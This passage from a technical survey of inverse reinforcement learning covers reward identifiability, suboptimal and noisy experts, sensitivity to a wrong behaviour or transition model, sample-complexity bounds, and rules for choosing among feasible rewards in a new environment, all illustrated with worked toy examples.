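Kim and colleagues warn against applying the exponential formula to random transitions. Suppose every action leads to each state with equal probability, and one state has a higher reward than the others. The formula predicts that trajectories through this state will be more common. But the expert cannot influence where it goes, so it takes all actions equally often, as it would under a constant reward. Cao and colleagues extend the positive result to random transitions when the observer knows the reward at the deadline. Their condition is that the available action sequences produce |S| linearly independent lists of expected discounted visits.

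*Learning true objectives* (Shehab, Aspeel and colleagues, 2024) also uses linear algebra to characterise several kinds of identifiability for problems with a deadline. When the reward is a weighted sum of known features, its tests can use that fact to reduce the number of unknowns.

If the reward can change at every step, the deadline no longer helps, because each step has its own |S| free numbers. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, look for the simplest of the possible rewards. In one version, this is the reward that changes least often. The algorithm works backwards from the deadline, extending the current period for as long as a single reward can explain the behaviour, and then starts a new period. This finds the smallest possible number of changes in polynomial time.

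The algorithm works because the state values at the end of a period do not affect whether one reward can explain that period. The published proof of this step adjusts the reward only at the last step of the period, so the reward would no longer be constant. The claim is still true, because if the final values change by a function δ of the state, we can add δ to the values at every step of the period and adjust the reward by the same shaping term throughout.

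Another version looks for the smallest number of features that could generate the reward at every step. This means minimising the rank of a matrix, which is hard to do exactly, so Shehab and colleagues use a convex approximation. Both versions return a reward that explains the behaviour, but they recover the expert's own reward only if it is simple in the assumed way.

### Other forms of randomness

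Not every preference for random choice turns the inequalities into equations. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) compares two experts who choose once between an action with reward 0 and an action with reward 2. One receives an entropy bonus with λ = 1 and takes the better action 88 per cent of the time. The other incurs a penalty equal to half the sum of the squared action probabilities. This penalty also discourages putting all the probability on one action, but the second expert still always takes the better one.

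If the rewards differ by d, and d is at most 1, the second expert does best to take the better action with probability (1 + d)/2. An observer can then calculate d exactly from how often the expert takes that action, provided d is below 1. If d is 1 or more, the expert never takes the worse action, so the observer learns only the inequality d ≥ 1.

Entropy avoids this because its slope becomes infinite as a probability approaches zero. Giving an action a small enough probability therefore always raises the entropy bonus by more than it lowers the expected reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that other smooth regularisers with this property also identify the reward up to shaping, while those that allow zero probabilities may not.

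Constraints can cause the same problem even with entropy. Suppose a safety rule lets the first expert take the better action at most 75 per cent of the time. The expert then takes it exactly 75 per cent of the time, so the log-odds are log 3, or about 1.1, although the true difference is 2. An observer who knows the rule can conclude only that the difference is at least 1.1, and one who doesn't will underestimate it.

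### Is the extra information only an assumption?

One objection to these results is that the extra information comes from the assumed noise rather than from the expert. When the expert goes to Near with probability 0.73, the entropy model with λ = 1 implies a difference in value of 1. With the squared penalty, the same probability implies a difference of 2 × 0.73 − 1 = 0.46. Near is the better choice under both models, which is all that the inequality implied.

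Randomness in the expert's choices can be informative, although the objection is right that frequencies alone do not measure preferences. In the economists' model, a private shock works like the payments in the previous section. It sometimes makes the worse route attractive enough to take, and how often this happens depends on how much worse the route is. The learner who offered payments knew the size of each one, but the observer here knows only how the shocks are distributed, so the measurement is only as reliable as that knowledge.

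A second environment can also be used to test the noise model. One expert is not enough for a test, because for any policy that takes every action with positive probability, some state-action reward fits it. Two experts give |S||A| equations, of which only 2|S| − 1 are independent if the environments are value-distinguishing. The remaining equations are predictions that the data can contradict. Cao and colleagues' environment with ten states and five actions has 31 of these.

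The factory example allows one test of the model. The log-odds of running a good machine plus half the log-odds of repairing a worn one must be the same for both owners, because the terms that involve the future cancel. In the table, the sum is 8.027 + 0.973 = 9 for the first owner and 6.901 + 2.099 = 9 for the second. If the second owner had λ = ½, the second owner's sum would be 18, and an observer who assumed that both had λ = 1 would discover the mistake. Passing the test does not prove that the model is right, and the next section considers what happens when the model is wrong.

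### As the randomness disappears

As λ approaches 0, the expert becomes fully optimal. In theory, the frequencies determine the differences in value unless λ is exactly 0. In practice, the differences become impossible to recover well before λ reaches 0.

The next table uses the Near-or-Far expert again, with γ = 0.9 and rewards of 1, 0 and 1.1 in Near, Detour and Far. Going to Near is worth 0.09 more than going to Detour. The last column shows roughly how many choices at Start an observer who knows λ would need to see to estimate this difference with a standard error of 0.01.

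| λ | Probability of going to Near | Choices needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.2% | 40,000 |
| 0.1 | 71.1% | 490 |
| 0.01 | 99.99% | 8,100 |
| 0.001 | all but 1 in 10³⁹ | out of reach |

The most useful expert to learn from is somewhere between very random and very careful. A very random expert chooses the actions with almost equal probability, and a very careful one almost never takes the worse action, so both are hard to learn from.

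Suppose the observer sees n choices and the expert goes to Near every time. The observer can be 95 per cent confident that the probability of going to Detour is below about 3/n, so the difference in value is at least about λ log(n/3). With 1,000 choices, this lower limit is 5.8 if λ = 1, but only 0.058 if λ = 0.01. For any fixed number of choices, the limit approaches 0 as λ does, leaving only the original inequality.

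## Imperfect experts and uncertain transition models

An expert who goes to Near gives the observer a true inequality only if the expert is optimal and the observer has the right transition model. Real experts make mistakes, and observers usually have to estimate transition probabilities from data.

### Experts who lose a limited amount

In the Near-or-Far example with γ = 0.9, let D be the value of going to Near minus the value of going to Detour:

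D = 9 R(Near) − 0.9 R(Detour) − 8.1 R(Far).

If an optimal expert goes to Near, then D ≥ 0. If the observer knows only that the expert's choice loses at most 0.05 compared with the best one, the observer can conclude only that D ≥ −0.05. The bound loosens by the allowed loss, as it did for a teacher who gives up some reward to inform.

Suppose a second imperfect expert goes to Detour and loses at most 0.2. Then D ≤ 0.2, so the two experts confine D to a narrow range. If the first expert is optimal, D lies between 0 and 0.2. The second expert's mistake therefore limits how much better Near can be, which optimal behaviour alone never does. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) finds that adding such experts to an optimal one can shrink the feasible set considerably, although it makes the set harder to estimate from samples.

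Kim and colleagues, in their 2026 paper on feasible reward sets, consider several demonstrators of whom none need be optimal. Demonstrator k has occupancy measure d_k and an allowance ε_k, an upper limit on its loss in average discounted reward. Their linear program for an optimal expert keeps its first condition, that v(s) − γP_{s,a}v ≥ r(s,a) everywhere. The second condition was an equation, and it now becomes an inequality with some slack:

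(1 − γ) × (expected v at the start) − r·d_k ≤ ε_k for every demonstrator k.

A single list of values v must satisfy all of these conditions. Each additional demonstrator adds one inequality, so the feasible set can shrink but not grow.

A new demonstrator can shrink the set of feasible rewards by visiting new state-action pairs. Suppose the existing demonstrators have visited N pairs between them. A reward of 1/N on each of these pairs and zero elsewhere makes all of these demonstrators optimal, because each earns the maximum on every step. A new demonstrator who spends a share α of the time on other pairs loses α/N under this reward. If the new demonstrator's allowed suboptimality is smaller than α/N, this reward is no longer feasible, so the set must shrink.

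Kim and colleagues then ask how much the true optimal policy could lose under the worst remaining reward. They prove two upper bounds on this loss. One applies when some weighted average of the demonstrators' occupancy measures is close to that of the optimal policy. The other relies on coverage. Suppose that under some wrong reward, the optimal policy loses more than δ and demonstrator k earns less than the optimal policy by more than ε_k − δ. Demonstrator k's total loss then exceeds ε_k, which rules the reward out. If at least one demonstrator rules out each reward under which the optimal policy loses more than δ, the optimal policy loses at most δ under any remaining reward.

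A finite group of demonstrators cannot provide exact recovery while every allowance is positive, although the paper's conclusion mentions it. Mixing a wrong reward with a constant one reduces every policy's loss by the same factor. With enough of the constant reward, every demonstrator's loss falls within its allowance, but the mixture still ranks the policies in the wrong order. The observer therefore needs a rule for choosing among the remaining rewards. Kim and colleagues pick the one that most favours the average demonstrator over a baseline policy known to be poor.

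They tested this on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals. Demonstrators who did not know about a portal walked as if it did not exist. For comparison, they also fitted one reward to all the data with a maximum-entropy method, which assumes that demonstrators choose partly at random. The table shows how much the optimal policy lost under each inferred reward.

| Demonstrators | Method | Loss with 1 demonstrator | Loss with 20 |
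|---|---|---|---|
| The k-th knows k portals | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| The k-th knows k portals | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knows one different portal | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Each knows one different portal | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

In the second case, only one demonstrator in 20 uses any given portal. A method that fits frequencies treats this as evidence against the portal, and adding more demonstrators does not correct the error. The feasible-set method checks each demonstrator's loss separately, so the demonstrators who don't use the portal cannot cancel the evidence from the one who knows about it.

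A test with a small language model gave a similar result. Each of five demonstrators used one arithmetic tool correctly and made incorrect calls to the other four. The model trained with the feasible-set method ranked a correct answer above a nearly correct one 75 per cent of the time with all five demonstrators, up from 64 per cent with one. The maximum-entropy method averaged 32 per cent, worse than guessing.

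All of this depends on the allowances, because one that is too small can exclude the true reward, and more data will not correct that. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes the same point about experts in several environments. If each of K experts may be suboptimal by ε, the guarantee worsens by 2Kε, and extra samples do not reduce this term. Kim and colleagues suggest treating unknown allowances as settings to tune, starting with generous ones.

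### Can behaviour reveal how rational the expert is?

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that an observer cannot also infer the allowance from the behaviour without further assumptions. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which is any rule that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill and biases. The observer knows the environment and the complete policy π, and looks for pairs (p, R) with p(R) = π.

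Every reward function belongs to such a pair, because one possible planner ignores the reward and always returns π. Several different pairs explain the factory owner, who runs good machines and repairs worn ones:

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Maximises total reward | The original reward |
| Minimises total reward | The original reward with all signs reversed |
| Follows the same habit whatever the reward | Zero everywhere |
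| Maximises today's reward only | 1 for what the owner does, 0 for anything else |
| Minimises today's reward only | −1 for what the owner does, 0 for anything else |

Amin and Singh's experiments with new environments can distinguish two rewards if the expert is optimal, but they cannot show whether an expert is maximising a reward or minimising its negative, because the two are equivalent in every environment.

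Someone who wants to help the owner could therefore do very badly. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that, for any policy the helper adopts, some reward function gives that policy at least half of the greatest regret that any policy could have under any reward. The owner's behaviour does not rule out any reward function, so this one could be the owner's.

One natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a planner and a reward, and their argument has four steps:

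1. Any pair that explains the policy can generate it with a few extra instructions, which apply the planner to the reward.
2. A few more instructions turn the policy into one of the degenerate pairs in the last three rows of the table. These pairs are therefore almost as short as the shortest pair of all.
3. Reversing the signs in both the planner and the reward also takes very few instructions, so simplicity barely distinguishes what a person wants from its opposite.
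4. A pair that people would consider reasonable is much longer, because it has to record every bias in detail.

The first three steps are theorems for any programming language in which these operations are short, but the fourth is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support this conjecture with an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of a person would have to specify how strong this effect is and why it is stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann add that judgements of what is rational differ between cultures, and even within one person from one occasion to the next.

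The fourth step is the easiest to dispute. The policy must already contain the effects of every bias, and the shortest program that reproduces it may represent the person's preferences and biases and compute the policy from them. The reasonable pair would then be the shortest, and the degenerate pairs would be the same program with a few lines added. The theorems allow this, since they show only that the degenerate pairs are close to the minimum. This is a good reply to the claim that simplicity favours the degenerate pairs, but a weaker reply to the third step, because the reversed pair would be only a few instructions longer. Whether that difference is enough to dismiss it depends on the programming language.

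Another objection is that the same argument would show that physics is impossible, since the history of the universe can also be split into absurd laws and absurd starting conditions. The cases differ because two splits that predict the same events are equally useful to a physicist, whereas a helper who acted on the reversed reward would do as much harm as possible.

Armstrong and Mindermann leave open the possibility of inferring preferences. People often agree when they judge each other's aims and mistakes, so they must share assumptions that do not come from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. Full optimality is one, and so is each allowance in the work of Kim and colleagues. Even a weak assumption can help. If the observer assumes that the owner would rather earn money than lose it, the observer can rule out the second row of the table.

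Researchers have also tried to learn the planner from data. Skalse and Abate report that Shah and colleagues (2019) learned a behavioural model and a reward in two separate steps, but found serious practical difficulties. Skalse and Abate also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021), in which wrong behavioural models caused large errors in the inferred reward and better models reduced those errors.

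### Which errors in the behavioural model matter

No behavioural model will be exactly right, so the observer needs to know how much a slightly wrong one distorts the inferred reward. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures this distortion on a scale from 0 to 1. It removes shaping and redistribution from the true and inferred rewards, scales each to length 1 and takes half the distance between them. A distance of 0 means both rewards rank all policies in the same order, and 1 means the orders are opposite. A distance of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees between the two rewards.

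For entropy-regularised experts, they give an exact condition for an error to be tolerable. The inferred reward is always within ε of the true one if and only if the real expert behaves as the model predicts for some reward within ε of the true one. The next table applies this framework to particular errors, assuming any reward of the form R(s,a,s′) is possible.

| The observer is slightly wrong about | Guaranteed limit on the distance |
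|---|---|
| The weight of randomness, λ | 0 |
| The probabilities with which the expert acts | none below 1 |
| The discount factor | none below 0.5 |
| The transition model | none below 0.5 |

A wrong λ is harmless because it only rescales the reward. The other three results hold however small the mistake is. For fully optimal experts, even a correct model doesn't guarantee a small distance, because two rewards can share an optimal policy but rank the other policies differently.

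Errors in the action probabilities matter most when the expert is nearly indifferent. With λ = 1, an expert in the Near-or-Far example goes to Near 50.5 per cent of the time if D is 0.02, and 49.5 per cent of the time if D is −0.02. A recording error of one percentage point therefore reverses the inferred preference, and the distance is 1, even though taking the wrong route lowers this expert's return by only 0.02. Because the measure ignores the size of rewards, the distance would also be 1 if the wrong route lowered the return by much more.

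If the observer assumes the wrong discount factor, potential shaping can make the inferred reward lead to bad behaviour. Suppose the factory owner's γ is 0.5 and the observer believes it is 0.51. Adding 0.51 Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward doesn't change the behaviour that the observer's model predicts, so the observer may infer a reward that includes this term. Let Φ be 1,000 for a worn machine and 0 for a good one. For the real owner, 0.5 Φ(s′) − Φ(s) is harmless shaping, but the remaining 0.01 Φ(s′) is a bonus of 10 each time the machine ends the day worn. An agent with γ = 0.5 that maximised the inferred reward would never repair the machine.

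This example works only if the potential is enormous. If Φ could be at most 100, the bonus would be at most 1 and repairing worn machines would still be right. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible rewards may avoid some of their negative results, if the restriction doesn't exclude the true reward. Their theorems are about the worst reward that fits the behaviour, and an observer who knows the rough size of the rewards may do much better.

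Errors in the transition model work in a similar way, through redistribution over next states. Skalse and colleagues proved that a reward with the right average under the observer's transition probabilities can have any average under the real ones, however close the two sets of probabilities are. The guarantees can be better when the reward does not depend on the next state, though the simplest rewards have a different problem.

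### How errors in the transition model tilt the half-spaces

With state rewards, the coefficients of each inequality depend on the transition model, so an error in the model rotates the boundary of the half-space. Suppose that going to Near always succeeds, but the observer estimates that it leads to Far 5 per cent of the time. The inequality 10 R(Near) ≥ R(Detour) + 9 R(Far) becomes

9.5 R(Near) ≥ R(Detour) + 8.5 R(Far).

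If Near's reward is 1 and Detour's is 0, the upper limit on Far's reward rises from 1.111 to 1.118, so the observer accepts a few rewards that are too high.

The rotation is small here because the two actions have very different effects. When their effects are almost the same, the rotation can be as large as 180 degrees. In an example based on one by Metelli and colleagues, the expert's action leads to a state called Up with probability 0.51 and to Down otherwise, while the other action leads to each with probability 0.5. The expert's choice implies that R(Up) ≥ R(Down). If the observer estimates 0.49 instead of 0.51, the inequality is reversed. If the true reward is 1 in Up and −1 in Down, the closest feasible reward is then 0 in both states. The same result holds whenever the true probability is above 0.5 and the estimate is below it, however close both are to 0.5.

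State-action rewards avoid this problem. The observer can keep 1 and −1 and add 0.02 to the reward for taking the expert's action. In general, let r be feasible under the true model P, with values V and some list of gaps. Keeping V and the gaps and replacing P by the estimate P̂ gives

r̂(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ(P_{s,a} − P̂_{s,a})V,

which is feasible under P̂. A small error in P therefore requires only a small change in the reward. Metelli and colleagues, in their 2023 paper, prove a version of this for rewards between −1 and 1 and problems with H steps. They also show that it fails if the observer insists on state rewards, on the same reward at every step, or on a minimum gap between the expert's action and the others. The last requirement can leave no feasible reward at all under the estimated model.

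State rewards leave much less ambiguity when the observer knows the transition model, but a small error in the model can completely change the conclusion. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that the effect of such errors on the inferred reward is intrinsic, persisting whether the learner infers the reward first and then plans in the new environment, or does both together.

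### How many samples the feasible set requires

In the simplest setting, the learner can try any action in any state and see where it leads, and can also see what the expert would do there. Metelli and colleagues' 2021 paper showed that trying all state-action pairs equally often requires on the order of

γ²|S||A| / ((1 − γ)⁴ε²)

samples, up to logarithmic factors. That result measured error in action values and compared one chosen reward from each set, the true and the estimated, with its nearest counterpart in the other.

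The 2023 paper requires every reward in each set to have a counterpart within ε in the other. With probability of failure at most δ, the necessary number of samples is on the order of

H³|S||A|(log(1/δ) + |S|) / ε².

If the transition model is the same at every step, the H³ factor becomes H². Sampling all state-action pairs equally often achieves this rate up to logarithmic factors, so no other strategy could do much better in the worst case. But the constants leave a wide gap between the bounds. With 20 states, 4 actions, 20 steps, an error of 0.1 and 99 per cent confidence, the lower bound is about 39,000 samples and the upper bound about 7 billion.

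### Finding the action that behaves differently

One part of the lower bound comes from a problem with a single important state. In this state, the expert always takes action a₀, which leads to a good or a bad state with probability ½ each. The agent then stays there. All the other actions have the same probabilities, except perhaps one, a\*, which leads to the good state slightly more often. The demonstration doesn't help identify a\*, because the expert never takes it.

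The learner nevertheless has to find a\* to describe the feasible set. Suppose the good state gives a reward of 1 on each of the next ten steps, the bad state gives −1, and a\* reaches the good state with probability 0.51. Its expected future reward is then 0.2 higher than that of a₀, so the expert's choice is optimal only if the immediate reward for a\* is at least 0.2 lower than for a₀. The other actions need no such penalty. A learner who missed a\* would accept a reward that is about 0.09 away from any truly feasible one.

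To detect a\*, the learner has to distinguish a fair coin from one that lands heads 51 per cent of the time. Doing so with 99 per cent confidence takes at least about 16,000 flips, and the learner has to test every alternative action. If the agent stays in the good or bad state for longer, a smaller difference in probability has the same effect on the reward. The number of samples therefore grows with H² as well as with |A| and log(1/δ)/ε². Repeating the problem across states and steps gives the remaining factors.

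The additional factor |S| comes from a second problem, in which a₀ leads to many states with equal probability. Each alternative action makes half of these states slightly more likely and the other half slightly less. The feasible set includes rewards that favour any combination of next states, so the learner has to find out which half each action makes more likely, and the number of possible halves grows exponentially with the number of states.

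### Finding the state to avoid

A learner who needs only one correct reward has an easier task. Komanduru and Honorio (2021), in *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study this task for state rewards. They place points on a sphere and connect them to form a solid with flat faces. The lines from the centre through each face form a cone, and cones over different faces don't overlap. For each face, they build an environment whose feasible rewards are exactly those in its cone, up to an added constant. A reward from inside one cone is therefore wrong in every other environment.

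The bound of order n log n, where n is the number of states, uses a solid with only n faces. In the corresponding environments, the expert's action leads to each state with probability 1/n. The rejected action is similar, but in each state it moves about half of one state's probability to a "trap" state, which differs between environments. Because the expert rejects this action, every other state must have at least as high a reward as the trap. To find a reward that fits strictly, the learner has to find the trap.

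The expert's policy is the same in all n environments, so only the observed transitions can help. Komanduru and Honorio combine two facts. There are n equally likely candidates, and each transition provides an amount of information of at most about 3.4/n. Fano's inequality then gives the minimum probability of error:

1 − (information in the data + log 2) / log n.

To bring this below one half, the learner needs a number of transitions proportional to n log n. With 1,000 states, the bound is about 800. In simulations with seven states and seven actions, the tested methods succeeded less than half the time when the number of samples was near or below a related bound.

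### Learning from a fixed dataset

These results for the feasible set assume that the learner can try any action. A learner with only records of the factory owner's behaviour never sees a worn machine run for another day. When the other rewards are known, the reward for running the worn machine can be at most 4, as before, if the machine would stay worn, and at most 0 if it would somehow become good. A reward below 0 is feasible in both cases, and one above 4 is feasible in neither. Whether a reward between 0 and 4 is feasible depends on transitions that the data do not contain.

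More records of the owner's usual behaviour would not narrow this range. The learner can only estimate a set that is certain to contain every feasible reward, or one that contains only feasible rewards. *Offline Inverse RL* (2024) proves error bounds for the first kind of set by pairing each reward under the true model with one that has the same action values under the estimated model.

### What optimal actions reveal about the transition model

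The opposite problem is to infer the transition model when the rewards are known. Batra assumes the most informative case, in which the observer knows which actions are optimal in each state for every reward function of a given form.

For state-action rewards, even this does not determine the transition model. Two models P and Q give the same optimal actions for every r(s,a) if and only if

Q_{s,a} = (P_{s,a} + (1/γ) e_s(L − I)) L⁻¹ for every state s and action a,

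where e_s is the row vector with 1 in position s and 0 elsewhere, and L is an invertible matrix whose rows each sum to 1. The same L applies to every state and action, and it converts values under P into values under Q. To prove that such a matrix must exist, Batra uses the rewards that make every action optimal under P. All actions must also tie under Q, and comparing the two sets of value equations gives L.

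A noisier version of the factory shows how this can happen. The table gives the probability that the machine is good the next day under two models.

| State and action | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Good, run | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Good, repair | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Worn, run | 0 | 0.1 |
| Worn, repair | 0.9 | 1.0 |

Every action is ten percentage points more likely to produce a good machine under Q. This raises the owner's expected future reward by the same amount for every action and machine state, so no state-action reward can lead to different optimal actions under the two models.

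Batra's theorem also shows that every gap between actions has the same size in both models, under every policy that picks one action per state. The optimal actions for all rewards therefore determine the gaps exactly, whereas the optimal actions for one unknown reward determine only their signs. If there are n states with m actions each and no transition probability is zero, the models near the true one that remain possible form a family of dimension n(n − 1), compared with mn(n − 1) for all transition models.

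Rewards that depend on the next state remove most of this ambiguity. Suppose running a good machine pays 5 if it stays good and −5 if it becomes worn, and everything else pays nothing. The expected payoff is 0 under P, so the owner is indifferent, but it is 1 under Q, so the owner should run the machine. Batra proves that rewards of this form determine the transition probabilities in every state with at least two actions. In a state with only one action, the probabilities can remain undetermined only if rewarding visits to that state would never change an optimal choice.

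Behaviour reveals the least about the transition model under state rewards. In another of Batra's examples, there are two states, and one action is always more likely than the other to lead to the second state. An agent who prefers the second state always takes that action, so its behaviour doesn't reveal the size of the difference in probability. When the reward is unknown instead, the order reverses, and behaviour determines state rewards most fully and rewards that depend on the next state least.

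Batra's theorems require the optimal actions for infinitely many rewards, although the classification for state-action rewards needs them only for rewards with a single best action in every state. It is still an open question how much of the transition model a finite set of well-chosen tasks would reveal.

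## What the inequalities decide in a new environment

An observer who only wants good behaviour in the expert's own environment doesn't need to know the reward fully. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, any policy that matches the expert's expected discounted total of every feature earns the same expected discounted reward, whatever the weights are. Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), give an algorithm that finds a policy that performs nearly as well as the expert's but may not recover the expert's reward.

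In a new environment, the expert's totals may be impossible to achieve, or a better option may have become available. The observer then has to find out whether the same policy is optimal under all the feasible rewards.

### A test for agreement

With state rewards, a policy is optimal in the new environment if the reward satisfies a finite list of linear inequalities, just as in the old one. A lemma that the mathematician Gyula Farkas published in 1902 shows when the old inequalities imply a new one. Let a₁, …, a_k be the lists of coefficients in the observed inequalities, and b the list in an inequality that the new policy requires. Then b·R ≥ 0 holds for every feasible reward R if and only if

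b = y₁a₁ + … + y_k a_k, with every multiplier y_i at least zero.

If b is a combination of a₁, …, a_k with nonnegative multipliers, then b·R is a sum of terms that are all at least zero. If no such multipliers exist, b lies outside the cone formed by a₁, …, a_k, and a hyperplane separates it from the cone. The vector perpendicular to that hyperplane, pointing toward the cone's side, is a reward that satisfies all the observed inequalities and violates the new one. A linear program finds either the multipliers or this counterexample. The policy is optimal for every feasible reward exactly when such multipliers exist for each inequality it requires.

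In the Near-or-Far example, the only observed inequality is 10 R(Near) ≥ R(Detour) + 9 R(Far), so a new inequality follows from it only if the new one is a non-negative multiple of it. The table shows three new choices at Start.

| Choice | Coefficients of Near, Detour and Far if Near is optimal | Settled? |
|---|---|---|
| Near, or an even lottery over Near and Detour | 5, −0.5, −4.5 | Yes, the multiplier is ½ |
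| Near, or a direct road to Far | 10, 0, −10 | No |
| Near or Detour, with γ = 0.99 | 100, −1, −99 | No |

Getting Near for certain is at least as good as the lottery under every feasible reward. The demonstration does not determine the direct choice between Near and Far. Rewards of 1 in Near, 0 in Detour and 1.1 in Far fit the demonstration and favour Far, while rewards of 1, 0 and 0 also fit it but favour Near. If the agent becomes more patient, the demonstration no longer determines the original choice either. With rewards of 1, 0 and 1.1 and γ = 0.99, going to Near is worth 100 and going through Detour is worth 108.9.

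A second demonstration can settle the direct choice between Near and Far even if the expert never faces that choice. Suppose that in another environment the expert can stay forever in either Detour or Far, and chooses Detour. This gives 10 R(Detour) ≥ 10 R(Far). Adding a tenth of this inequality to the original one gives 10 R(Near) ≥ 10 R(Far).

The sum can also include limits on the rewards. If all rewards are between 0 and 1, Far's reward can be at most 0.1 higher than Near's, as before. An agent who goes to Near therefore loses at most 0.9, after discounting for the first step, although the direct choice between Near and Far remains unsettled.

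### Choosing the reward with the widest margin

When the test fails, the observer needs a rule for choosing among the feasible rewards. Ng and Russell's heuristic, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, is a linear program. For each state, it takes the expected value of the next state after the expert's action and subtracts the same quantity for the next-best action. It maximises the sum of these margins minus a penalty, c Σ|R(s)|, which favours small and simple rewards. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) show a variant that sums the margins over all other actions. Both versions need a limit on the size of the rewards, since doubling every reward doubles the margins.

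If rewards must lie between −1 and 1, the program for the Near-or-Far example maximises

10 R(Near) − R(Detour) − 9 R(Far) − c Σ|R(s)|.

| Penalty weight c | Near | Detour | Far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Between 1 and 9 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Between 9 and 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Above 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A state's reward becomes zero once the penalty outweighs its contribution to the margin. R(Start) contributes nothing, so any penalty makes it zero. Unless the penalty is large enough to make every reward zero, the observer predicts that the expert would ignore a direct road to Far.

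The rule assumes, without evidence from the demonstration, that the rejected option was about as bad as it could have been. Rewards of 1, 0 and −1 give a margin of 19, while rewards of 1, 0 and 1.1 give a margin of 0.1. An expert would behave identically in the original environment under either set of rewards, but the program would never select the second set.

### Averaging over the feasible set

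*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) instead minimises the average loss over the feasible set. A policy's value is linear in the reward, so its average value over many rewards is its value under the average reward, or centroid. The policy with the smallest average loss is therefore the optimal policy for the centroid.

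The centroid depends on how the observer weights the rewards. With equal weight on all feasible state rewards between −1 and 1, the averages in the Near-or-Far example are about 0.36 for Near, −0.03 for Detour and −0.30 for Far. An observer who used them would also choose Near over the direct road.

Lazzati and Metelli prove that giving every reward function equal weight can favour some policies over others before the observer has seen any behaviour. Suppose an expert can go to state A forever, go to state B forever, or take a lottery that leads to each with equal probability. The rewards for each state and action are drawn uniformly from −1 to 1, and γ is 0.9. The lottery is optimal only if its immediate reward makes up for the risk of ending in the worse state. This happens in fewer than one case in seven, so the observer starts out expecting the expert to avoid lotteries.

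To fix this, they spread the weight evenly over state values and gaps instead of rewards. They limit the size of both, and adjust the limits on the values so that every deterministic policy gets the same total weight. The average reward, or centroid, then follows from r(s,a) = V(s) − γP_{s,a}V − gap(s,a). Positive and negative values are equally likely, so V averages to zero. The gap is zero for the expert's action and averages half its limit for any other. After rescaling, the centroid in states the expert visits is 1 for the expert's action and 0 for every other action. In unvisited states, where any action could have been the expert's, it is 1/|A| for every action.

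For an entropy-regularised expert who visits every state, the same approach gives the reward log π(a|s), up to scale. This is the short-sighted reward with every state value set to 0.

These centroids only restate the policy, but an agent that maximises one in a new environment repeats the expert's actions and also tries to reach states where the expert's action is known. When Lazzati and Metelli reversed the effects of the four movement actions in a simulated 10-by-10 grid, the centroid produced a policy close to the one that best reproduced the expert's original occupancy measure, except that it treated all visited states as equally important.

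The margin rule and the centroid can give different answers even about the lottery over Near and Detour. Suppose the expert went to Near by turning left at Start, and turning right led to Detour. In the new environment, turning left leads to Near with probability 0.9 and to Detour otherwise, while turning right always leads to Near.

| Rule | Value of turning left | Value of turning right | Choice |
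|---|---|---|---|
| Widest margin, with rewards of 1, 0 and −1 | 7.29 | 9 | right |
| Centroid of state-action rewards | 9.55 | 9 | left |

The agent that uses the centroid turns left despite the risk of Detour because the action itself is rewarded. No feasible reward that depends only on the state makes turning left better than turning right. But if rewards may also depend on the action, the expert may have turned left because it liked doing so, and the demonstration no longer determines which turn is better.

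The observer can determine an optimal expert's centroid exactly after seeing every state that the expert visits. If there are ten such states and each appears in at least a tenth of trajectories, about 70 trajectories are enough to see them all with 99 per cent confidence.

### Limiting the worst case

A more cautious observer can make the choice with the smallest worst-case loss across the feasible rewards and report that loss, as Lazzati and Metelli (2025) propose in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. If the loss is too large, the observer should collect more data or accept a weaker guarantee.

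Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the agent faces the direct choice between Near and Far. Far's reward may be up to 0.1 higher than Near's or up to 1 lower, so the agent can lose up to 0.9 by going to Near and up to 9 by going to Far. It minimises its worst-case expected loss by choosing at random, going to Far with probability 1/11, which limits that loss to about 0.82. Under the margin rule, it would always go to Near and could lose 0.9.

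This rule needs no assumption about which feasible rewards are likely, but its answer depends heavily on the limits. If Detour's reward could be as low as −9, Far's reward could be either 1 higher or 1 lower than Near's, and the agent would have to choose between them by tossing a fair coin. Finding the best policy under this rule is also computationally hard in general.

It is easier to estimate how much better one given policy is than another. In the direct choice, with rewards between 0 and 1, the return from going to Near minus the return from going to Far lies between −0.9 and 9. The midpoint, 4.05, is wrong by at most 4.95, whereas an estimate based on an arbitrary feasible reward could be wrong by 9.9. Lazzati and Metelli give an efficient algorithm for this problem that can combine demonstrations with other feedback. With six pieces of feedback in their test, a difference in return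 had to lie between −0.62 and 1.02. The midpoint was 0.2, and the true value was 0.39.

They also show that if the observer has to name a single reward, the one with the smallest worst-case loss may not be feasible. With ordinary distance as the loss, that reward is always feasible when linear inequalities define the feasible set, but it may not be for a recording that stops at Fork, where the midpoint of two feasible rewards does not fit the recording.

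### Transfer from experts who choose at random

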